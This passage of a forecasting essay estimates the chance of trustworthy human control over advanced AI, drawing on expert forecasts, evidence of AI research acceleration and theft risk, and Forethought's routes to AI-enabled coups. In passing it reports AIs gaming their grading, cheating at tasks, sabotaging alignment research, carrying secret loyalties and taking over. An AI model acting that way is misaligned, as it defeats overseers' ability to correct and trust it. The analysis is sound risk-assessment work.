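*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming figure over a shorter period. It describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They put the chance of catastrophic results from the centralisation of power at more than 10 per cent, even in a scenario with practical countermeasures.

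"Catastrophic", however, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harms such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". One expert could have pictured a monopoly that overcharged its customers by $100 billion while another pictured a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might need to be grouped with outcomes that kill 100 million people rather than one million. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in the same scenario. The study is good evidence that experts take the concentration of power seriously, but it cannot be used to put a number on s or t.

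Estimates of coups miss some ways control could become untrustworthy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes a country that still holds elections. Biased AI from big technology companies helps parties choose candidates those companies like, and unemployed voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A handful of people then decide foreign policy and investment. Nobody has staged a coup, but this future fails the middle standard. Hadshar gives no probability when describing this scenario. An estimator who took s from Davidson and assumed everything else went well would leave it out.

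The platforms also have figures close to p, the chance that a given holder has control at the start. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 per cent chance that a for-profit company's research group would develop the first AGI, and an 11 per cent chance that a government project's would. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gave a 33 per cent chance of a singleton, meaning a single dominant power rather than several rivals. None of these figures is exactly p, because a government could take over the company that develops AGI first.

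### Permanent losses

Other forecasters start from the total chance that humanity ruins its future, then split it by cause. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to do so. If they do not eliminate humanity, he gives a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The cause could be a partly misaligned AI, an AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

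Alexander's main reason for optimism about the AIs is that they may solve alignment before they can take over. Millions of copies of an AI no cleverer than the best human researchers could do the equivalent of centuries of work on the problem. He also finds today's language models surprisingly friendly. But he notes that many AIs already cheat at their tasks, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately do bad alignment research.

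He thinks a chief executive who tried to become a dictator by corrupting a company's AI would need too many accomplices among the staff who train and guard it. He finds a government plot scarier, but expects the American public would have many chances to learn of it and stop it.

Alexander's two figures give a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 chance of a permanent loss and a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of none. If every permanent loss counts as a failure of control, the probability of trustworthy control is at most 56 per cent. The probability is lower by the middle standard, because the 56 per cent includes good futures in which people cannot correct whoever is in charge. Alexander thinks that even after most successful coups "things probably go fine", since a secure dictator would have little reason to be brutal. The 56 per cent includes those coups and any futures in which well-meaning AI runs everything.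 If they made up a quarter of it, 42 per cent would remain. By the low standard, which a kind dictator can meet, the probability would be closer to 56 per cent.

The figures also cap H at 80 per cent. Some of the other losses would lower it further, because people disempowered by a partly misaligned AI no longer have control. Alexander does not say how the 30 per cent divides among its causes, so readers cannot work out his probability of an abhorrent regime from it.

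Alexander's forecast for the year 2100 comes closer to the high standard. He gives a 40 per cent chance that it will look like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20 per cent chance that it will also look like utopia to us. The difference between the two figures includes futures in which very effective bread and circuses keep people happy while they lose important parts of human life. These figures don't depend on who is in charge, so they aren't probabilities of trustworthy control either, but few people have published any figure for a future that good.

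Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, arrived at a similar total in 2023. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete:

- 22 per cent for AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for AI that humans build and 7 for later AI that those systems build in turn.
- 9 per cent for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war.
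- 15 per cent for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or humanity driving itself crazy.

Christiano put the probability that most people would die because of an AI takeover at 11 per cent, half his probability of a takeover.

Christiano's figures can be compared with Alexander's once they are restated as chances given no AI takeover. Christiano leaves a 78 per cent chance of no takeover, and his other two categories add up to 24 per cent. The chance of some other irreversible loss, given no takeover, is therefore 24 ÷ 78, or about 31 per cent, almost exactly Alexander's 30. The match is partly luck, because Alexander's figure includes partly misaligned AI, some of which Christiano would have counted as takeover. Still, both think humanity has about a 30 per cent chance of ruining its future in some other way if AI does not take over, and a coup that led to a permanent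 dystopia would be only one of those ways.

Their estimates of takeover also depend heavily on how hard people try to prevent it. Alexander's estimate is 20 per cent if companies do as much safety work as they were doing in 2026, and 50 per cent if they do only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Christiano's estimate for AI that humans build rises from 15 per cent to about 50 per cent if nobody tries to prevent a takeover. A reader who expects companies to cut back on safety should therefore not use the lower figures for H.

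Christiano may no longer hold his 2023 estimates. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worried that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He gave no percentage, and "high" could mean 10 per cent or 60. He may also have mostly changed his view of the timing, because his earlier estimate covered the ten years after powerful AI arrived, whenever that was. Either way, an estimator choosing H for the next few years should give this warning more weight than the 2023 estimate of 22 per cent.

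An entry in an essay contest for the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted on an internet forum in May 2023, gave a lower estimate. It put the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe from AGI at about 12 per cent if somebody develops AGI by 2070. About half of that was the risk of losing control of an AI, and the rest was from other causes.

The calculation began with Metaculus forecasts from that year, which gave a 38 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that such a catastrophe would be due to AI. Multiplying these gave a 17 per cent chance of a catastrophe due to AI. Dividing by a 65 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 raised this to 26 per cent. A tree of scenarios then suggested that 45 per cent of these catastrophes would be unrecoverable, which reduced the estimate to about 12 per cent.

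The 12 per cent result is sensitive to the 46 per cent starting point. By April 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 30 per cent chance that a global catastrophe would be due to AI. Using that figure and keeping everything else the same lowers the result to about 8 per cent.

A bigger problem for estimating trustworthy control is that the calculation covers only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, so it excludes a dictator who takes over without killing that many people. The half without loss of control is largely about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so it is little help in estimating s, t or u. The 12 per cent is mostly useful for estimating H, since people who are dead or permanently disempowered do not control AI.

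The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute has the same limitation, because it also defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, in this case within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 1 per cent chance by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 per cent. Subtracting any of these figures from 1 would not give H, because AI could take over without killing that many people, and that many people could die while humans remained in charge.

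Forecasters disagree widely even on extinction, which is a clearly defined event. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Alexander's 20 per cent estimate has no deadline. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AGI and a 50 per cent chance that it comes less than ten years after, which suggests about a third for less than five. A third of 20 per cent is roughly 7 per cent, so the deadline explains much of the difference between the two estimates, but not all of it.

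### Why averaging the estimates does not work

The table sets out the main estimates, with the letters of the formula that each one informs.

| Source | Event | Time span | Condition | Probability | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution, July 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the US | 30 years | None | About 10% (about 2% from trends without AI) | s |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | Head of an AI company becomes dictator | No limit | No AI takeover | 2% to 20% | s, some t |
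| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | At least two of eight large democracies turn authoritarian | By 2040 | Rapid AI progress | About 25% | s, t |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from centralised power | 2025 to 2030 | Practical countermeasures | Over 10% | s, t, u (loosely) |
| Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | First AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | No limit | Current safety effort | 20% | H |
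| Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | Other permanent loss | No limit | AI does not eliminate humanity | 30% | H, t, u |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible damage to the future | 10 years after powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | 46% | H, t, u |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | None | "High" | H |
| Forum contest entry, May 2023 | Unrecoverable catastrophe from AGI | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 | About 12% | Mostly H |
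| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% | H (loosely) |
| Metaculus, April 2025 | "Positive transition" to superhuman AI | By 2300 | None | 50.8% | P (loosely) |

Averaging the failure estimates does not give an overall probability of failure, because some of the outcomes they measure overlap. Alexander's 44 per cent already includes coups that lead to abhorrent regimes, so the average mixes a whole with one of its parts. Averaging 10 per cent from Davidson, 11 from the middle of AI Futures Project's range, 44 from Alexander, 46 from Christiano and 12 from the contest entry gives about 25 per cent, but this does not imply a 75 per cent chance of success.

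Adding the figures would also be wrong, because it would count some coups twice. One person could consistently believe both Davidson's 10 per cent and Alexander's 44 per cent.

The estimates are also not independent. AI Futures Project thanks both Alexander and Davidson for help with its scenario, and draws heavily on the Forethought report about coups. Alexander mostly defers to AI Futures Project on when powerful AI will arrive. Agreement among people who have read one another's drafts is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

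The forecasters also warn against taking their numbers too literally. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The contest entry notes that using single guesses throughout, instead of ranges, rules out any analysis of uncertainty. Alexander estimated a 20 per cent chance of doom before he considered an international pause on AI realistic. He now gives such a pause a 40 per cent chance, but he kept his estimate at 20 per cent instead of lowering it to 12, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because he rounds. He concedes that he may also be too attached to the number.

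Christiano wrote that readers should treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which makes even the first digit doubtful. He recommended against deferring to any of them, including the 15 per cent for takeover by AI that humans build, the only one related to his day job. He explained that he might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Such changes are many times larger than the 2-point difference between his total and Alexander's.

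## Estimating who will hold the most capable AI

Published forecasts contain little about pᵢ, the chance that a given holder controls AI at the starting point, so it has to be estimated from evidence about the developers. Three possible holders are enough for a first attempt: one company, one government-led project, or several evenly matched rivals. A joint project by allied governments would count as government-led.

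A company or government is the sole holder only if its AI is so far ahead that nobody else's could keep it in check. The split therefore depends on how large the leading developer's advantage becomes, whether a government takes over, and whether somebody steals the model.

### How a lead grows

Suppose two developers' speed of progress depends only on how good their own AI already is. The leader scores 100 on some scale of capability, and the follower scores 75. If both scores grow by 10 per cent a month, the follower reaches 100 after about three months. A year later, it is still about three months behind, and the leader's score is still a third higher.

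In an intelligence explosion, the growth rate would rise because better AI does better research. Suppose each developer's monthly growth rate, in per cent, is a tenth of its score, so that a score of 100 grows by 10 per cent a month and a score of 200 by 20 per cent.

| | Leader | Follower | Leader's score ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 75 | 1.3 |
| After a year at a steady 10 per cent a month | 314 | 235 | 1.3 |
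| After a year with a rising growth rate | 1,966 | 359 | 5.5 |

Even as the rate of progress rises, the follower stays between three and four months behind the leader. But the leader now gains far more capability in those months than it used to, so its advantage can become overwhelming even if the time lag never grows.

Real developers affect one another's progress. A follower can shorten the lag by hiring the leader's staff, copying its published methods and studying its products. The lag can also grow, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic was the smaller of the two, so its faster growth also shows how insecure a lead can be.

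Computing power also limits how much a leader gains from having better AI researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and software efficiency. If AI speeds up only software, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. The growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and about ninefold for software efficiency, give a similar figure of about 2.7 times.

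Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the same model, a rival with ten times the experiment compute could keep up with a company whose researchers work ten times as fast. The model is deliberately simple, but it is a reason to track who owns the datacentres as closely as who has the most capable AI.

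### How far ahead anyone is now

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks examining the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

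This compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show that the company is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for the difference, both about measurement rather than a widening lead. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of the conclusion. The redactions also suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals do not.

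OpenAI, which published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), seems to be speeding up too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed.

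The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They discussed ideas behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

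By a different measure, Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. This percentage is not comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts work done under human supervision and OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish alone. Still, the two figures together make it less likely that one company has a way to speed up its research that the other lacks.

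The best public models are also close together. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 just behind on 166 points each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Anthropic held the lead alone with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

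Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of eight points on this index between open and closed models, and equates it to about four months. Eight points may now take less time to gain, since Anthropic gained the eight points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in ten weeks at most. If Google can move as fast, it was about two months behind.

The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shows how quickly a wider group of developers catches up with the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

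The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry measured it for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months if the trends in Mozilla's figures continued, but that seems unlikely because open developers learn from the closed models they are trying to match. Open models are 4.4 months behind in these figures, and the length of task they can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Raschka's figures also don't show the lag steadily shrinking. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175.

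All these gaps are between public models. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that used its best AI for research and sold only weaker versions could be much further ahead than its products suggest, so an estimator should account for this possibility.

### Whether a government takes over

A government might regulate AI companies, put officials on a joint council with them, or own the whole project. It controls the most capable systems only if it decides how developers train and use them. A law requiring a company to pass a safety test before releasing a model leaves most of those decisions with the company.

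The case for a national project is largely military. *The Manhattan Trap*, which opposes the idea, says supporters believe the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. They argue that if a race is inevitable, democracies should win it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

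A single project could also pool the compute that American companies now use to compete with one another. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. On Cotra's model, a project with seven times its rival's experiment compute and equal labour would make discoveries about 2.6 times as fast. That overstates the benefit of pooling, because most of this compute serves customers and a merger would not free all of it for research. But a merged project would avoid running the same experiments several times, and companies that no longer feared losing to one another might take more precautions.

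Pooling would also remove the rivals who might check the project, which is one reason Forethought thinks a single project raises the risk of a coup. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing is self-defeating even if the assumptions behind it are true. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American datacentres before anyone finished building it. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. These dangers are in addition to the threat to democracy at home.

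On this view, each side would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it expects the other to. That makes the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement could therefore hold if each side could verify that the other was keeping to it.

The argument against racing is strong, but its assumption that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI has become less plausible. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were using versions of their commercial models to do AI research, so the same datacentre might serve customers and design a more capable model on the same day. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which is much harder than counting them. Without reliable verification, a trust dilemma can easily end in a race.

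An estimate of pᵢ should depend more on what governments will do than on what they ought to do. A president might start a national project for bad reasons, or fail to start one despite good reasons. Rapid progress gives officials a stronger motive to take over, but less time to notice what is happening, pass a law and move the staff and datacentres under new management.

Governments could easily notice too late that a company's models have crossed an important capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A government relying on that review would have had information nearly four months old, a longer delay than the gap between the best open-weight models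 and the best closed ones.

If AI improved gradually instead, governments would have more time to act but less reason to. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that rival states could then develop similar AI and stay roughly even with each other. Officials might be content to regulate companies and buy their products, as they do with most other technologies.

### Theft of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Training a leading model requires enormous compute, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating that work. A thief can also retrain the copy to remove its developer's safeguards. AISI makes the same point about models whose weights companies release deliberately, and adds that nobody can recall those weights.

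A developer whose weights are stolen still has them, so theft would usually result in two holders instead of one. In the example of the two developers, the follower's score would rise from 75 to 100 overnight. Theft therefore moves probability mainly from a single holder towards rivals in balance.

How long the balance lasted would depend on compute. A state with a seventh as many chips could run only about a seventh as many copies, and the original developer would soon have a better model. To keep up, the state would need to steal again or use its copies to improve its own research. Stealing the methods used to build a model might be more useful in the long run, because the state could use them to train its next one. Employees can also take methods with them from memory.

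Theft matters most when progress is fast. If a comparable open-weight model will be released in three months, stealing the weights only gives the thief that capability three months sooner. But if AI improves as fast as in the last row of the table, those three months could determine who ends up in control.

There is little direct evidence about the companies' defences. Bot Mutiny reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI was running up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. Monitoring is only one part of security, but it matters more as agents do more of the research, because a hijacked agent could help an outsider steal the weights.

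More is known about the attackers' tools, which are becoming cheap. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 patches for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model found ways to attack six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, in hacking tests on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Defenders have access to even better models, but they have to protect every employee and supplier because a thief needs only one way in.

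None of this gives a precise probability of theft. Successful thefts could also stay secret, since a thief would want to hide them and the developer may never find out. Government ownership would probably bring stricter security, but it would also make the project a more obvious target. Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy.

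### Turning the evidence into three numbers

Suppose the starting point is again the arrival of AI that can do all the work of AI research. An estimator might give a 25 per cent chance that a government has taken charge of the leading project by then. This is higher than the Metaculus forecast of 11 per cent for a government project developing the first AGI because it allows for a government taking over a company's project. If a government is in charge, the estimator might give its project a 60 per cent chance of being far ahead of everyone else, after allowing for theft. The United States has most of the compute, but China has the best open-weight model and a strong motive to steal a better one. The probability that a government-led project is the sole holder of the most capable AI is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 per cent.

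In the other 75 per cent of futures, companies still run the leading projects. A 20 per cent chance that one of them gets far ahead seems reasonable. The top companies' public models are only months apart, and at least two are using AI to speed up their research. But a lead of a few months could become decisive, and private models could be further apart. If theft eliminates the lead in one in five of those cases, the chance that one company is the sole holder is 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12 per cent.

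The remaining 73 per cent is the probability of rivals in balance. The two probabilities of a sole holder add up to 27 per cent, a little below the 33 per cent that Metaculus forecasters gave for a singleton. The sum should be lower than their figure, because a singleton could also be an AI that had taken over.

These figures cover all futures, but the formula uses shares of only those in which humans keep control. Suppose humans keep control in 60 per cent of the futures where one developer gets far ahead and in 75 per cent of the rest. A lower chance of control in the first group is plausible if such leads mostly come from very fast progress, although a developer with a secure lead could also use it to slow down. Multiplying each share by its chance of human control and dividing by the sum of the results gives about 10 per cent for one company, 13 per cent for a government-led project and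 77 per cent for rivals.

| | All futures | If humans keep control |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 12% | 10% |
| One government-led project | 15% | 13% |
| Several rivals in balance | 73% | 77% |

The least certain input is the 20 per cent chance that a company gets far ahead. Someone who expects growth to keep accelerating, and thinks companies will keep their best models to themselves, might put it at 50 per cent. The share for one company, across all futures, would then rise from 12 to 30 per cent. If an evaluator with access to several companies found that only one was speeding up, that would be good evidence for this change. Smaller gaps between the companies' private models would be a reason to go below 20 per cent.

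Someone who expects an early crisis, such as the discovery that China had stolen a leading model, might put the chance of a government taking charge at 50 per cent. The estimates would then be 30 per cent for a government-led project, 8 per cent for one company and 62 per cent for rivals. A later starting point would also favour governments by giving them more time to act.

The 77 per cent for rivals covers very different situations. Three American companies with similar AI are all subject to one government, which could still take them over, whereas the United States and China have no government above them. An estimator who expects these cases to turn out differently should split the entry in two before estimating how trustworthy the actors in each case would be.

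## Estimating the chance that a small group seizes control

A few people could later take the most capable AI from whoever holds it at the starting point. In the formula, sᵢ is the probability that this happens to holder i. Nobody has yet seized a state with AI, so there are no past cases to count. But there have been many ordinary coups, and their history shows which obstacles have stopped plotters so far and might not stop them in future.

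### How often coups happen

The standard list of coups comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of a state's elite openly and illegally try to remove the head of the government. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They still update the list, and in August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

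In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu (2024) matched the list to types of government. The rates below follow from Zhu's counts. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Type of government | Country-years since 1950 | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Successes per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
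| Rule by a dominant party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Rule by one strongman | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Military government | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 8.3 |

About half of all attempts succeeded, and that share hardly varies between types of government. What varies is how often anybody tries.

At a rate of 1.2 successful coups per 100 country-years, a democracy would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. That is far too high for the United States, because Zhu's sample includes many democracies that were young and poor. Mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours points out.

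*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) provides a better starting point for rich countries. It estimates that a country with America's income and political history has a 0.04 per cent chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy by the Polity project's definition, and a 0.6 per cent chance by the stricter test of whether Freedom House still rates it "free". Coups caused 44 per cent of past breakdowns on the Polity definition and 23 per cent on Freedom House's. Multiplying the yearly chances by these shares gives about a 0.2 per cent chance that a coup ends democracy within ten years on the Polity definition, or 1.4 per cent on Freedom House's.

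Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the data end in 2020 at the latest. The general finding is more robust. In the Polity data, no democracy has failed when its estimated risk was as low as America's in 2018. The nearest case is Greece in 1949, whose risk was about five times as high. But the forecast assumes that whatever protected rich democracies in the past will keep protecting them, and AI might change that.

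Lists of coups also leave out an important kind of seizure, in which a leader already in office tries to take more power. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly, but lawmakers blocked them (Just Security, *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison, finding that he had conspired with his defence minister to paralyse parliament (Cyprus Mail, *S Korea's ex-president Yoon jailed for life over insurrection*, 2026).

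South Korea was rich and had been a democracy for more than thirty years. But Powell and Thyne's definition excludes what Yoon did, because he already headed the government. Heads of state are among the people best placed to seize power with AI, so a rate based only on attempts to remove them is too low.

### Why plotters have needed other people

A coup is a gamble, and Zhu sets out the plotters' calculation. Let p be the chance of success, B the value of winning and C the cost of losing, which may be prison or death. The gamble is worth taking if

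p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B and C are about equal, p has to be more than one half. That roughly fits the record, in which half of attempts succeed. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is not evidence about the governments they attack. Many plots never become attempts. Of the 1,161 events in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, 472 succeeded, 408 failed, and most of the others were conspiracies that ended earlier.

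If Capozza is right, AI that made coups easier might raise the number of attempts while leaving the success rate near one half. People now deterred by terrible odds would have good ones. The rarity of coups in rich democracies is therefore weak evidence that nobody there wants to seize power.

The odds of a small group seizing control have been very low, largely because other people can refuse to help. In March 1920, supporters of Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin with a naval brigade, but senior civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp fled within days. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

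The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why a few refusals can have such a large effect. He sees a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do whatever the others are about to do, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. War on the Rocks reports that most said they had joined the side more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. On this view, the refusals in Berlin and Moscow mattered partly because everyone still undecided could see them.

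Human soldiers can still hold back a coup if they act less from conscience than from a wish to join the winning side. A plotter has to persuade many people at once that the coup will succeed, and any of them may doubt it or report the plot. Machines that obeyed one person would not wait to see who was winning, and a plotter might not need many of them. In Capozza's model, extra people add nothing to a coup unless they bring weapons, command or closeness to the centre of power, so automating the units around the capital could matter more than automating the rest of the army.

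### Three routes to a coup with AI

The report on AI-enabled coups by Forethought describes three routes: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

AI with a singular loyalty could be used to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Only somebody who already has authority over a large institution could do this, most obviously a head of state or a senior commander. A military coup of this kind needs robots and drones that can fight without human crews. A slower coup through the civil service needs AI that can do officials' jobs, including those meant to restrain the leader, such as running elections.

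The people who buy such systems need not intend a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which the robots should obey when the two conflict.

Forethought's main remedies are to train military AI to refuse illegal orders and to divide command over it. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could use a large force only by giving orders through those officers. Alternatively, several people could have to approve any order to a large force, and a court could possibly have a veto. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

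The law is least clear when it matters most, such as in a constitutional crisis where a president and a court may each accuse the other of acting illegally. If military AI always deferred to the court, the judges could stage a coup. Dividing command of the AI prevents one person from settling the dispute by force, although it doesn't resolve who is right.

A secret loyalty gets around a different check, the vetting that a government or army does before it uses an AI system. The heads of AI companies are best placed to build in such a loyalty, although Forethought also worries about officials, senior employees and foreign governments. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would take so much skilled labour. AI that can do AI research would remove that difficulty, since an executive could give it the work.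 Even then, a secret loyalty in a chatbot would not give the executive control of troops, so they would have to wait for governments and armies to adopt the AI.

Most of the remedies are rules about who may do what inside the company. Different teams would control different stages of training, and more than one person would review every change to the code. Independent auditors would examine the finished model and its training data. Forethought insists that these rules also apply to the most senior executives, who could otherwise demand an exemption. A government can also protect itself by buying AI from several companies and using each company's systems to check the others', though this works only while the companies are about equally capable.

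A plotter is normally held back in part by opponents whose tools are about as good as the plotter's own, and exclusive access to the best AI removes this check. Company executives could get such access, as could officials who restrict the best AI to themselves on security grounds. They would need AI much better than human experts at political strategy, hacking or designing weapons, but they would not need the army to have adopted AI first. Even without robots, a president with the only superhuman team of AI lawyers and campaign strategists might win landslides, prosecute opponents selectively and find gaps in the constitution.

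Sharing AI capabilities can reduce the risk that a small group seizes control, but it can also help terrorists and hostile states, so Forethought treats each capability differently. It would usually give AI for strategy to the public, and AI for hacking first to the people who defend important systems. It would keep research on AI weapons restricted, but have several public bodies oversee it. Even when a capability is too dangerous to make public, Forethought strongly opposes letting one person or group have it alone.

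One of the three routes can make another more likely. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, and exclusive access to the best AI would make that loyalty harder for others to find. Because the routes can occur together, adding their probabilities can overstate the total risk. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs ranges from 5 per cent, if they always occur together, to 15 per cent, if they never do.

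### A company head who takes over

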